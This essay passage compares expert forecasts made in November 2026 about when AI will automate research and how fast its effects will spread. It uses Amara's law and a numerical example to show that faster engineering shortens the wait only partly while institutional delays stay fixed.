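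### The dispute in November 2026

People who had seen much the same evidence drew very different conclusions that month. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast it has effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

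Patel changed his mind in the other direction. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because a researcher can test whether a change makes training more efficient, much as a computer can check a proof, without a deep theory of why the change works. He isn't arguing that AI must be generally able because it proved something hard. Ord objected that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without doing either.

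The critic Cindy Wu answered that most of the work in AI research is turning a vague goal into something measurable that a model can't cheat on. Patel thinks loss and other general measures, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, are good enough. METR's finding that AI models couldn't design a useful test supports Wu, at least for now.

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will start improving itself so efficiently that it makes, say, ten years of progress in six months without more computing power. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Although Erdil warned against judging AI by its current abilities, his median date for full automation is 2040, so he still expects the largest effects to be well over a decade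 away.

Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about how likely a milestone is. Kapoor and his co-authors disagree with Patel partly about that, but mainly about how much a milestone would change things if it were reached. Kapoor's group and Patel could both be partly right if AI matches the best researchers by 2029 but hospitals, courts and most firms still work much as they do now. Some of this will be testable soon, since Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

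### How long the short run lasts

Most people who cite Amara's law think of the short run as lasting years or decades. Faster research could shorten that, but not in proportion. Patel imagines a year with as much progress as the six or so years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Suppose a technology would normally take 20 years to raise productivity, with 12 years for engineers to improve it and invent what goes with it, and eight for people to retrain, reorganise and change the rules. If AI makes the engineering six times as fast, those 12 years shrink to two but the other eight stay the same, so the total wait only halves, to 10 years.

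Expectations could also become less accurate during those ten years, because the newest systems would pull ahead of the ones most organisations had learned to use. Anyone who judged AI's impact by the newest systems would then overestimate it by more than before.

The delay between a milestone and its impact would differ greatly between settings. An AI company can use a new model at once, so a forecast for next year may already be a long-run forecast there. Forecasters who habitually discount bold claims could therefore greatly underestimate the impact on AI companies and still be right to discount such claims about medicine.

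Even the eight years in the example aren't fixed. Kapoor and his co-authors treat slow clinical trials as a problem to work on, and ask whether regulators could accept more testing by computer simulation. A forecaster predicting when AI will cure a disease therefore has to predict what regulators will decide, which no benchmark measures.
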